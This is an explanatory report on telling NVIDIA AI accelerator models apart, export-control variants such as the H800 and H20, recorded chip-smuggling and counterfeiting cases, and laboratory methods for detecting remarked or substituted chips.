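# Telling AI accelerator models apart and detecting remarked or counterfeit chips

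## What makes one AI chip model different from another

AI accelerators are processors built for the matrix arithmetic used in AI. The best-known are data-center GPUs (graphics processing units, chips originally designed to draw images) from the American company NVIDIA. The United States restricts exports of the fastest models. Anyone checking compliance with those restrictions, or with a future agreement that caps a party's computing power, needs to know which chips a data center actually contains. For example, an inspector might pull a card from a rack that the data center's operator has declared to be all H100s, a model NVIDIA introduced in 2022. Even if the card's label reads H100, the inspector still needs a way to verify that the chip inside is one.

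Export law treats AI chip models differently. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, added license requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it sees a higher risk there that chips will be diverted to people who aren't allowed to have them. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that data centers abroad must also identify their end users if they serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba. Only some chips may be held lawfully in China itself. NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) there in the third quarter and has since stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). An inspector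 who finds a Hopper chip in a rack therefore has to know which one it is to tell whether it is there lawfully.

### One die, several products

NVIDIA uses the same silicon design for more than one chip model. Every H100 contains a die (the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits) with the internal name GH100. The full design has 144 compute units, identical blocks that do the arithmetic, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors, but the H100s on sale have fewer switched on. Wccftech, a hardware news site, lists 132 active units for the H100 SXM, the version for large servers, and 114 for the H100 PCIe, which plugs into a standard expansion slot. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Launches Hopper H100, World's Largest AI And Compute Accelerator* also gives 144 for the full die and 132 for the SXM version, and NVIDIA's white paper includes a diagram of the full GH100 with its 144 units.

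The missing units are a result of how chips are made. The GH100 measures 814 square millimeters and holds 80 billion transistors, and a die that large is likely to have a faulty part. Discarding every imperfect die would be too expensive, so the manufacturer tests each one, sorts it by how much of it works, and sells the better and worse dies as different models. This practice is called binning. According to Spheron, a cloud company, a GH100 die that cannot run 132 units reliably can still ship as an H100 PCIe. The claim comes from a vendor's blog rather than from NVIDIA, but published core counts are consistent with it. Each compute unit has 128 general-purpose cores and 4 tensor cores (the circuits that multiply matrices), so 114 units should have 14,592 and 456. Integral System, a French reseller, lists exactly those counts for the H100 PCIe.

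The manufacturer can switch off unwanted units by burning fuses, which are one-time settings that permanently disable or configure part of a chip. It can also fuse off working units if a market or a regulation calls for a slower product.

Models also differ in choices made after the die is sorted. The die goes into a package with a substrate, stacks of memory and a cover. The GH100 die has controllers for six memory stacks and 60 megabytes of cache, but the H100 SXM uses five stacks and 50 megabytes. The PCIe version has an older type of memory that moves 2 terabytes per second (TB/s), compared with 3.35 on the SXM. NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, runs at 900 gigabytes per second (GB/s) on the SXM and 600 on the PCIe card. The board sets the limits on power and cooling. NVIDIA's H100 data sheet lists up to 700 watts for the SXM and 300 to 350 for the PCIe card, both configurable.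 Firmware, the low-level software stored on a card that starts it and sets its limits, can also affect the model name the operator's software displays.

A declaration that lists a chip only as "H100" is too vague. It should also name the version, because the SXM version is almost a third faster at matrix arithmetic than the PCIe version, though both are genuine H100s.

### What silicon, fuses and firmware leave behind

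A difference in silicon is the easiest for an inspector to establish, at least if the operator lets someone open the package. The A100, from NVIDIA's previous generation, uses a die called GA100, and no setting can turn it into the H100's GH100. The two chips also differ in what they can do. NVIDIA lists a speed for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic on the H100 but not on the A100.

Fuse settings are harder to check because chips with the same die design can be sold as different models. An H100 SXM and an H100 PCIe share a die design, so a photograph of the die would confirm the family but not the model. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, notes in discussing export rules that manufacturers often reduce a chip's performance during testing and packaging, so a bare die can rate higher than the finished product. An inspector therefore has to infer fuse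 settings mostly from the chip's behaviour, such as how many compute units a program can occupy at once and how fast they work. Fuses are permanent, however, so if an inspector establishes that they limit a chip to 114 compute units, the chip will keep that limit.

Firmware is not a reliable way to tell models apart. Two cards with the same silicon and fuses can differ only in firmware, and loading a different file can turn one into the other. For example, NVIDIA restricted cryptocurrency mining on gaming cards, and users removed the restriction.

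Data sheets give a chip's speed but not how NVIDIA enforces it, so they don't show which layer, such as fuses or firmware, holds a given restriction. This is a serious gap for the models in the next part, where an export chip differs from the full model in only one or two figures. A limit set by a fuse is permanent, but if the limit is in firmware, the operator might be able to turn the export chip into the full model after an inspection.

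### Export variants

An export variant is a model with reduced performance, made to stay under an export-control threshold, which is why these chips have unusual combinations of specifications. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, using whichever number format gives the highest result. The rate must be for dense matrices. NVIDIA's headline figures are often twice as high because they assume sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros.

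The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations per second (312 TFLOPS), so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The US rule of October 2022 set a threshold of 4,800, but it also had a criterion for how fast a chip could exchange data with others. NVIDIA kept the A100's arithmetic performance, slowed its link to other chips, and sold the result as the A800 to customers in China, Hong Kong and Macau. According to *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, a Lenovo Press guide from a company that sold servers with both models, the only difference is the speed of the NVLink interface, which is 400 GB/s on the A800 and 600 GB/s on the A100. The H800 was the equivalent version of the H100. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, this slightly modified H100 was on the market for nearly seven months before the government blocked it.

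In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the link criterion and added performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimeters. Export Compliance Daily reported that officials said the density threshold would capture the A800 and H800. By the arithmetic above, dropping the link criterion was enough to capture both chips, since their TPP was already over 4,800.

Within weeks, NVIDIA responded with the H20. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) described it and two smaller chips as "perfectly straddling the line". Under the thresholds CSET sets out, a data-center chip escaped control if its TPP was below 2,400 and its performance density was below 3.2. On a die of 814 square millimeters, a TPP of 2,400 gives a performance density of 2.95, so a chip of that size reaches the TPP limit first. At 16 bits, that limit allows just under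 150 TFLOPS, and the commonly cited figure for the H20 is 148.

The table below compares these models. The A100 figures come from NVIDIA's data sheet (2021), and those for the H100 and H200 from the company's later sheets, with sparsity figures halved. The A800 figures come from Lenovo Press, and most of the H800 figures from Integral System. The H800's 16-bit rate is inferred from its tensor-core count, which equals the H100 PCIe's. There seems to be no public data sheet for the H20. A would-be buyer who asked for one on NVIDIA's developer forum was told to try the sales team (12150073, *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*). Entries marked "reported" are figures that circulate in the trade and deserve less trust than the rest.

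| Model | Die | Dense 16-bit rate (TFLOPS) | Double-precision rate, ordinary / tensor cores (TFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | NVLink (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 80GB SXM | GA100 | 312 | 9.7 / 19.5 | 80 | 2.04 | 600 |
| A800 80GB SXM | GA100 | 312 | 9.7 / 19.5 | 80 | 2.04 | 400 |
| H100 SXM | GH100 | 989 | 34 / 67 | 80 | 3.35 | 900 |
| H100 PCIe | GH100 | 756 | 26 / 51 | 80 | 2 | 600 |
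| H800 PCIe | GH100 | about 756 (inferred) | 0.8 / 0.8 | 80 | 2 | 400 (reported) |
| H20 | GH100 (reported) | 148 (reported) | 1 (reported) | 96 (reported) | 4.0 (reported) | 900 (reported) |
| H200 SXM | GH100 | 989 | 34 / 67 | 141 | 4.8 | 900 |

The A100 and A800 match on every performance figure except the speed of the link to another GPU. An inspector with only one card has no good way to tell them apart by performance, because measuring that speed requires at least two cards and the connection between them.

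The H100 and H800 have the same die, unit counts and memory, but the H800 has lost nearly all of its double-precision performance. Double-precision arithmetic uses 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulation depends on and AI hardly uses. Integral System lists 24 TFLOPS for the H100 PCIe and 0.8 for the H800, a factor of 30. The loss would barely affect a Chinese AI company, but an inspector could detect it by timing a double-precision calculation on a single card.

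Published figures vary between sources and over time. Integral System gives 24 TFLOPS, while NVIDIA's data sheet gives 26. NVIDIA listed the H100 SXM's memory bandwidth as 3 TB/s at launch and 3.35 TB/s in a later data sheet. A measurement that differs from the published figure by a tenth is therefore weak evidence of anything, and an inspector does better to compare the card with a reference sample, a chip known to be genuine.

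The H20, an export variant, is worse than the H100 at some tasks and better at others. It has about 15 percent of the H100 SXM's matrix speed, which makes it a poor choice for training large models, but its memory is larger and about a fifth faster. Memory speed matters when a trained language model generates text, because much of the time is spent fetching the model's weights from memory. According to Patel and colleagues, the H20 is more than 20 percent faster than the H100 at this task. IFP argued on these grounds that export controls should use memory bandwidth as a criterion.

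You can't tell an H200 from an H100 SXM by matrix arithmetic speed either, because the two have identical rates in every number format that NVIDIA lists. Only the memory differs. Here too, one name can cover different products. NVIDIA also sells the H200 as a slower slot-mounted card, the H200 NVL, and has used the name A800 for a workstation card with half the memory of the A800 in the table.

The newer Blackwell generation differs more from all of these. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA HGX B200 180GB 1000W GPU* lists the B200 with 180 GB of memory and 1000 watts of power, compared with 80 GB and at most 700 watts for the H100. The B200 joins two large dies in one package and has more than twice the H100's dense 16-bit rate. No Hopper chip could match its speed in a test, but a B200 deliberately slowed to Hopper speed might be harder to tell from a Hopper chip.

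### What might be in the slot instead

Research on counterfeit electronics has its own list of frauds. Talukder, Ferdaus and Rahman (2021), in *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips*, distinguish recycled, remarked, cloned, overproduced, tampered and defective parts, along with parts that have forged papers and parts that a counterfeiter has reverse-engineered. That list serves buyers of ordinary components. Some of it matters less here. Cloning an 80-billion-transistor die would take a leading-edge factory, and an H100 that a factory had made in excess of its contract would still be an H100, so no test of the model could flag it. For accelerators in a declared rack, these are the substitutions to worry about:

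1. A dummy unit, which is a non-working replica in the housing of the real thing. It can pass a visual check and a count, and it fails as soon as someone asks it to compute. The next section describes a case with dummy servers.
2. A working chip with a different die, such as an A100 or a gaming GPU behind an H100 label. The silicon itself is the evidence, and so is any function that the older die lacks.
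3. A lower bin or an export variant of the right die, such as an H800 declared as an H100. Opening the package will not help much. Material for this substitution is plentiful: IFP estimated in 2025 that China already had roughly a million H20s.
4. A remarked part, on which someone has replaced the markings so that it passes for another model, grade or date. Remarking usually goes together with one of the two previous substitutions, and it leaves physical traces of its own on the surface.
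5. Altered firmware on a genuine card. The alteration can make the software display a better model's name, or it can impose or remove a limiter, meaning a restriction that slows the chip on certain work.
6. A recycled part, a used chip that someone sells as new. Talukder and colleagues cite an estimate that recycled parts make up more than 80 percent of the counterfeit market.

Recycling differs from the other kinds of counterfeiting because a used H100 is still an H100, so an inspector who only wants to count H100s can accept it. Recycling does matter to a buyer who paid for a new chip. It also matters to inspectors who rely on a chip's history, because an operator could show them worn-out cards and keep the good ones somewhere else.

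### Overstating and understating

An operator can lie about a chip by claiming it is a better or worse model than it is. An operator who overstates the model would usually be hiding that the real chips, such as H100s, have gone to a buyer who isn't allowed to have them, and that weaker chips have taken their place in the rack for the inspection. An operator might understate the model to pass off a controlled chip as a permitted one, for instance at a border or at a site with a cap on its computing power.

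Performance tests are much better at detecting overstated performance than understated performance. A chip cannot run faster than its circuits allow, so if a card completes an H100's work in the time an H100 needs, either it is at least that good or another machine is doing the work. A low score doesn't rule out a more capable chip, because anyone can make a chip run slowly.

A chip can be limited to imitate another only if it matches or beats that chip in every column of the table. An A100 can imitate an A800 this way, an H100 PCIe can imitate an H800, and an H200 can imitate an H20. If the reported figures are right, an H100 cannot imitate an H20. Its computing speed can be reduced to 148 TFLOPS, but it has only 80 GB of memory to the H20's 96 GB, and its memory bandwidth cannot be raised from 3.35 TB/s to 4 TB/s. An H20 has enough memory and bandwidth to pass as an H100, but its computing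 speed is far too low. A test that measures both computing speed and memory would therefore detect either chip passing as the other, while a test of computing speed alone would detect only an H20 passing as an H100.

US rules already address exporters who understate a chip's performance. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) opened a path for licensed sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 fits under both limits, at about 15,800 and 4,800 GB/s. Before each shipment leaves the country, an independent American laboratory must test a sample and confirm that TPP, memory bandwidth, link bandwidth and memory capacity are "at or below" what the exporter declared. This test is meant to catch chips that are better than declared. It doesn't help the inspector with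 the H100 rack, because a dummy unit performs no operations and so falls below every limit. The laboratory must also certify that the exporter's description is accurate, which would rule out a dummy. But even on a strict reading, the rule doesn't solve the harder problem of a chip that runs slowly in the laboratory under firmware that its owner can later replace, since that chip would meet all four limits on the day of the test.

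## Recorded cases of false labels, dummy hardware and counterfeit parts

The best-documented recent frauds are much cruder than slowing down a chip for a laboratory test. In one case, according to American prosecutors, smugglers filled a warehouse with replica servers that didn't work. In another, workers covered NVIDIA's labels with the name of a company that apparently didn't exist. Both cases came to light through criminal investigations, and court files only describe people who got caught. The files are evidence that somebody tried a trick and of the checks it faced, but not of how many other people got away with it.

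### Dummy servers in a rented warehouse

In March 2026 the US Department of Justice charged three men connected with Super Micro Computer, an American company that builds AI servers around NVIDIA's chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang worked in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Super Micro is not a defendant. On the day the charges became public, Supermicro (2026) announced that it had put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its relationship with Sun.

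The main official account, the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, is a press release that summarises the indictment. Everything in the indictment is an allegation. Liaw and Chang allegedly had executives at a Southeast Asian company, called Company-1 in the court papers, order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro delivered the servers via Taiwan, and Company-1 then had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. The chips inside included H100s, H200s and B200s, according to Nonproarchive's summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

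Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. Most headlines use this total, but the largest amount that the release specifically describes as diverted to China is at least $510 million, all of it in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

The smugglers then had a problem, because anyone who visited Company-1 would expect to find the servers there. As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and started audits, according to Nonproarchive, and Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. An outside commentator told Fortune (2026) that the compliance function had apparently not detected the scheme. That seems a little unfair, because the staff were suspicious enough to go and look but were misled by what they were shown.

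For an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly staged thousands of dummy servers where Company-1 was supposed to be storing the real ones. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers. The Department's press release gives only rough numbers. It mentions thousands of dummies but quotes an FBI official who put the real servers sent to China in the hundreds.

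In December 2025 the US Commerce Department came to inspect Company-1's purchases. Some of the dummies from August went back on display. Beforehand, Sun and another broker allegedly unboxed them, used a hair dryer to loosen and reattach labels and serial-number stickers, and packed them into Super Micro boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed the two men doing this the day before the inspection (December 18, according to EconoTimes). Prosecutors also allege that Sun answered the inspectors' questions while pretending to be an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

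Accounts differ on where the stickers came from. The Department of Justice describes the men removing and attaching stickers on the boxes and the dummies. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters that the stickers came off the real machines. If so, the serial numbers were genuine and would have matched Super Micro's shipping records. But someone with the invoices could also have printed new stickers with the right numbers, so a serial number on a sticker is evidence of little more than that someone had the number.

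### What Sun admitted and what remains alleged

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in Manhattan federal court on October 8, 2026, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The counts included conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The March charges had three counts against each man, none for obstruction.

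EconoTimes refers to a plea agreement of November 12, but Sun must have pleaded earlier, because Reuters had reported the plea a month before that date. So had Bloomberg, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). The November date may belong to another filing. The count of 2,107 comes from the same EconoTimes article, so it deserves a little caution too.

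Liaw pleaded not guilty on April 1, 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and is due in court in May 2027. Chang has not appeared in court. Sun's agreement requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors request it, so more detail about the warehouse may emerge.

Sun's plea makes it much harder to doubt that there was a conspiracy, but it doesn't prove every detail of the indictment, and it proves nothing against Liaw. After the plea, Reuters still attributed the dummy servers and false statements to the indictment rather than to Sun's admissions.

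### Which simple check would have exposed the dummies

Switching one on would have done it. If the replicas didn't work, none of them could have started up and listed its GPUs.

To check a server in a warehouse, an inspector has to unpack it and plug it in, but doesn't need to run the GPUs at full load. Eight H100s can draw 5,600 watts between them, which is more than an ordinary wall socket supplies. Servers of this class also contain a small management computer that starts as soon as the machine has mains power and can usually report at least some of the installed parts. A replica with nothing behind the front panel would fail this check.

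Opening the chassis needs only a screwdriver, but how well this check works depends on what was inside the replicas, which the Justice Department's release doesn't describe. Anyone would recognise an empty case, but one with imitation heat sinks bolted over scrap circuit boards might fool an auditor who had never looked inside a real unit. Photographs of a genuine unit, or better still a genuine unit for comparison, would make the check much stronger.

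A short benchmark adds almost nothing when checking for dummy servers, because a dummy would already have failed to start. It becomes useful if the smugglers fill the warehouse with working servers that contain A100s instead of H100s. Those servers would power on and look right to most people, even with the lid off.

Opening one box might have been enough for any of these checks, as long as the inspector chose it. Prosecutors allege that the real servers had already left for China, which suggests that most or all of the boxes on display held dummies. If the smugglers had mixed in a few hundred real machines, the inspector would have had to open more boxes. If Company-1's staff had picked the box, they would have needed only one working server to pass.

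A better test might not have helped in August, though, because the auditor may not have been there to run it. According to KEYT, a local broadcaster, prosecutors allege that one compliance auditor was off-site, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for, and that Sun took photos and videos of the staged servers for the auditor instead. Nonproarchive reports that Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and worked with Company-1 to manage access. An auditor who had only images taken by the party under inspection could not have tested any of the 2,107 servers.

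Another clue required no access to the hardware. Company-1 had supposedly bought expensive, high-end AI servers and then left them in a warehouse. Chang allegedly helped produce false leases to suggest that the company had enough data-center space for them. An inspector could have asked to visit that space or see its electricity bills. If each of the 2,107 servers held eight H100s, the GPUs alone could draw nearly 12 megawatts, and the company would have had to buy that power if it was really using them.

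The evidence described in the Department's release is camera footage and encrypted messages between the people involved. The release doesn't attribute the scheme's discovery to any hardware test, and it doesn't state whether the Commerce Department's inspectors were fooled in December. The hair dryer came to light because cameras recorded it. A similar warehouse without cameras might have passed its inspection, which would then have been recorded as a successful check.

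### Genuine chips under an invented brand

The men in the Super Micro case allegedly used worthless objects to stand in for valuable ones. A case brought in Houston instead involves smugglers disguising valuable chips as cheap parts to get them out of the United States.

The Department of Justice's December 2025 press release *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes the investigation Operation Gatekeeper. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others falsified shipping papers and exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. More than $50 million of the money came by wire from China.

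The relabeling was alleged in the charges against another man, Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York. According to the complaint, intermediaries bought NVIDIA GPUs by falsely claiming that they were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no license. The GPUs went to American warehouses, where people working for Gong allegedly replaced the NVIDIA labels with ones bearing the brand name SANDKYAN. A third man, Benlin Yuan, was charged with conspiring to violate export controls. Gong and Yuan were still awaiting trial when the Department announced the case, so the relabeling was still an allegation, unlike Hsu's smuggling.

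The evidence for this allegation is unusually direct because an undercover agent saw some of the relabeling. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a Commerce Department special agent's sworn statement against Yuan, describes a visit to a New Jersey warehouse on May 12, 2025. Two men whom the smugglers called engineers were unboxing NVIDIA baseboards, the large circuit boards that carry several GPUs. They had sheets of preprinted labels with new barcodes and stuck some of them over NVIDIA's product codes. When the undercover agent asked why, one of the men said it was for "export purposes".

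Agents who came back the next day found that someone had taped over the anti-tampering tape on the boxes. New labels on the outside described the contents as "Adapter Group", made in Taiwan, and carried made-up model numbers and new serial numbers and QR codes. The government seized more than $30 million worth of GPUs and other equipment. Fox also found export filings since March 2025 for adapter groups, modules and boards. The filings stated that no license was required and left the export-control classification blank.

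Such jobs were apparently routine. O'Neill (2025) reports in *Criminal Complaint*, the corresponding statement against Gong, that one of the engineers admitted doing them four or five times. A man who later returned to China had trained him before his first job, and the labels were always at the warehouse when he arrived. He told agents he suspected the work was "not a good thing".

The disguise would have been easy to detect. Some of the stickers covered NVIDIA's own codes, so a customs officer could have found them by peeling the stickers off. A sticker also doesn't change the firmware, so a GPU that someone plugged in and started would still have shown up as NVIDIA's. Performance tests are usually poor at catching a chip declared as weaker than it is, but one would have worked here because the papers described an adapter, which doesn't multiply matrices. An H100 labeled as a weaker NVIDIA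 chip that was legal to export would have been much harder to catch.

According to Fox, Yuan told an employee not to put fake labels on a separate batch of GPUs because the labels might look suspicious. The employee took off the NVIDIA labels and left the GPUs unlabeled.

The smugglers organised the most careful inspection in either case. After the government had removed the equipment from New Jersey, the buyers' side believed that the undercover agent had stolen it and offered $1 million to get it back. But they wouldn't pay until their own people had inspected and inventoried the goods in person. Yuan helped find six inspectors, at least four of them employees of his company. Their paperwork listed 91 H200 baseboards, 43 A100 modules, 14 cards, 2 complete servers and 29 motherboards, with photographs of the relabeled boards. Super Micro's auditor, by contrast, allegedly accepted photos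 and videos in place of an in-person inspection.

Here too, the authorities learned of the fraud from people, after agents received information about pallets in a warehouse. Both cases show what smugglers did when they expected an inspector to count boxes or a customs officer to read a form. Prosecutors did not allege that anyone faked a benchmark, but there was no reason to fake one if nobody was going to run it. Designers of an inspection scheme that relies on benchmarks should expect opponents to put in more effort.

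### Older counterfeits

Historically, most chip counterfeiting has involved sellers cheating buyers. The buyer eventually plugs the part in, so the seller has to use techniques that produce a part that works at least for a while.

Remarked Pentium processors circulated in the 1990s. Intel sorted its Pentiums by the speed at which they ran reliably and printed that speed on the package. On early models, motherboard settings determined how fast the chip ran, so a dishonest dealer could buy slower Pentiums, replace the printed speed with a higher one and sell them for more. The buyer's computer then ran the chip at the false speed, often without obvious trouble, but the chip ran hotter and the computer was more likely to crash.

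Many of these chips would therefore have passed a speed test, because they did run at the speed on the label, though without Intel's assurance that they could sustain it. Intel later locked the ratio between the processor and motherboard clock speeds inside the chip. It also released a free program that compared a processor's running speed with its rated speed. Overclocking and relabeling would not work well on the models in the previous section. A new label on an H100 PCIe does not restore the compute units that NVIDIA has disabled, and the card's power limit would prevent raising the clock speed enough to make up for them.

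The largest official inquiry was the US Senate Armed Services Committee's investigation of military equipment, published in 2012 as *Inquiry into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense Supply Chain*. Investigators asked defense contractors, parts distributors and testing companies about suspected counterfeits they had found in 2009 and 2010, and counted about 1,800 cases covering more than a million parts. They traced more than a hundred of these cases through the supply chain, and more than 70 percent of those led to China. Many of the parts were old chips pulled from discarded electronics, cleaned, remarked and sold as new.

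Those parts had turned up in equipment for military aircraft, including memory chips in the cockpit displays of C-27J and C-130J transport planes. L-3, which made the displays, investigated the memory chips after too many of them failed in its own testing. Counterfeits are often discovered this way, so the record contains more bad fakes than good ones. Nobody has a reason to send a used chip to a laboratory if it keeps working. The committee also found that, before the Senate asked, companies had not reported most of the suspected counterfeits to the Defense Department or to criminal investigators.

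For *DOD Supply Chain* (2012), investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, set up a fictitious company, joined online trading platforms for electronic parts and bought 16 items, all from vendors in China. Seven had genuine part numbers that were obsolete or rare. For another five, the GAO requested real parts but with manufacture dates after production had ended. The last four had part numbers that the GAO had invented.

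None of the 16 parts was legitimate. A laboratory judged all 12 parts with real part numbers to be suspected counterfeits after methods such as electron microscopy and X-ray analysis showed signs of remarking. For the parts with impossible dates, vendors had altered the markings to show the date the customer wanted. Four vendors were willing to sell parts that did not exist.

The GAO warned that its results didn't generalise, so they don't show how common fakes were on those platforms. It deliberately asked for parts that were hard or impossible to supply honestly, and it bought from the vendors with the lowest prices. Test purchases still have an advantage over court files, because the investigator records every result, including genuine parts. The same method would work for accelerators. Somebody could buy H100s from several dealers, have a laboratory compare them with reference samples,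 and publish how many were what the dealer had promised.

### The closest precedent

Sellers have passed off old, cheap NVIDIA gaming cards as newer models by altering their firmware, the kind of fraud that the inspector with the H100 rack has to worry about. For example, a GTS 450 from 2010 could be made to identify itself as a GTX 1050 Ti. The seller could add a matching sticker and box. When the buyer plugged the card in, Windows displayed the name of the better card because it relied on the firmware for that information. The card also produced a picture, so the buyer saw nothing wrong until they tried to play a recent game.

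These cards would power on and display the expected model name, but they would fail a benchmark badly because firmware cannot make an old die as fast as a new one. In 2018 the website TechPowerUp updated GPU-Z, its free program for identifying graphics cards, to put the word "fake" before the model name when it recognises one of the old chips behind a newer name. It checks only for older chips that counterfeiters were known to use, so it could miss a fake that uses a different chip.

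Labeling an A100 as an H100 would be the same fraud with more expensive hardware, but neither of the big recent cases involved it. The Super Micro dummies allegedly didn't work at all, and the SANDKYAN boards were genuine. EconoTimes describes five American prosecutions over NVIDIA equipment bound for China, with 14 defendants in total. As it describes them, none is based on passing off a working chip of one model as another. They are mostly about front companies, false destinations and altered packaging. In one, the supposed buyer of the GPUs was a real-estate firm that had never completed a property deal.

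The absence of remarked accelerators from these cases is only weak evidence that nobody sells them. The investigators were following shipments, payments and messages, and had little reason to test whether a chip labelled as an H100 really was one. The most likely victims would also keep quiet, since a buyer in China who paid a smuggler for H200s and received something weaker could not easily complain to the US Commerce Department.

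## Inspecting markings, packages and dies

A laboratory that received a card labeled H100 would start with the cheapest nondestructive checks. It would open the chip's package last, because that usually destroys a part worth tens of thousands of dollars. In between, it could use several methods to examine the package's surface or see through it. Engineers developed most of these methods on small, cheap parts in black plastic, such as memory chips and microcontrollers (the simple processors in appliances and machines), and some work poorly on accelerators.

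The table gives a typical order. Most of the times are rough figures for one part in a laboratory that already has the equipment and a reference sample. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (Thummala, Winton and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the days-to-weeks figure for both three-dimensional X-ray scans and taking a chip apart.

| Step | What it can reveal | Equipment | Time per chip | Does the chip survive? |
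|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and codes | Impossible dates, lots that don't match | Manufacturer's records | Minutes | Yes |
| Optical microscopy | Sanding, coatings, poor lettering | Microscope, good lighting | Minutes | Yes |
| Solvents and scraping | Old markings under a new coating | Solvents, hot plate, blade | An hour or so | Yes, with a damaged surface |
| X-ray image | Missing or wrong parts inside | X-ray cabinet | Minutes | Yes |
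| X-ray tomography | The same in three dimensions | Scanner, trained analyst | Days to weeks | Usually |
| Acoustic microscopy | Cracks, gaps between layers | Ultrasound scanner, water | An hour or so | Yes |
| Infrared or terahertz imaging | Uneven coatings, or circuits behind bare silicon | Special camera or scanner | Minutes to hours | Yes |
| Opening the package | Design and marks of the die | Acid or heat, microscope | Days to weeks | Usually not |

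### Papers, codes and surfaces

The markings on a chip usually include more than its name. *Quantifiable Assurance* (Ahmed, Bepary and colleagues, 2022) lists a part number, a lot or date code, the manufacturer, the country of manufacture and certification marks, among others. An inspector can compare these with each other and with the shipping papers in a few minutes. For example, a 2020 date code can't be genuine on an H100, which came out in 2022. No two cards should have the same serial number.

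This check is much stronger with NVIDIA's help, because the company knows which lot codes exist and which model each belongs to. A mismatch is then good evidence of fraud, but a match proves little, as with serial numbers, because a forger can copy a valid code.

To remark a plastic chip, a counterfeiter sands off the old lettering, hides the scratches under a thin black coating that resembles the original plastic, and prints or engraves new lettering. Each step can leave traces. Under a microscope, an examiner may see parallel scratches, coating that has run over an edge, or faint remains of the old letters. The coating also tends to fill in the small round dimple that many plastic packages have next to the first pin. The top may have a different texture from the underside, which counterfeiters often leave alone.

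If the surface looks suspicious, the examiner can rub it with solvent. Mild solvents remove some inks but leave many coatings intact, so laboratories also use stronger, heated ones or scrape the surface with a blade. The chip will still work afterwards, but an operator who has to put it back into service may object to the damage to its surface.

SAE International's standard *AS6171/2A Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by External Visual Inspection* (2017) includes separate methods for general inspection, detailed inspection, remarking, resurfacing, dimensions and surface texture. ("EEE" stands for electrical, electronic and electromechanical.) The detailed inspection includes weighing the part. Measuring the part's dimensions can help reveal sanding, which makes the package thinner. For surface texture, the laboratory uses a scanning electron microscope, which can distinguish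 molded plastic from a sanded or coated surface that looks the same to the eye.

These procedures are for electronic components with metal leads, circuits, multi-chip modules and similar parts, and SAE notes that other types may need extra criteria. An H100 is a kind of multi-chip module, but the back of its die is bare silicon. The solvent tests would be useless there because there is no black plastic coating to dissolve. To change the marking, someone would have to grind or engrave the silicon itself, which would probably leave scratches too.

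### Recognising one particular package

The methods so far compare a chip with what genuine chips generally look like. An inspector can also photograph a chip while everyone still trusts it and later check whether the chip in hand is the same one. *COUNTERFOIL*, which Dhanuskodi, Li and Holcomb presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2020, does this with the surface of ordinary plastic packages.

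Manufacturers make these packages by pressing liquid epoxy, filled with crushed quartz or alumina, into a mold around the die. The surface texture depends on the roughness of the mold, where the filler particles end up, and how the plastic shrinks as it hardens, so even packages from the same mold differ slightly.

To enroll a chip, the packaging company sticks on a small machine-readable label and photographs the surface next to it. Software picks out up to 1,000 distinctive points per square millimeter in a square 2 millimeters wide. The company digitally signs the record of these points and stores it in a database. A buyer later photographs the chip and uses the label to look up the record. The software works out how the chip's position, angle and scale differ between the two photographs, then counts the enrolled points that have a close match within two pixels of the expected place. The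 chip passes if the count exceeds a threshold.

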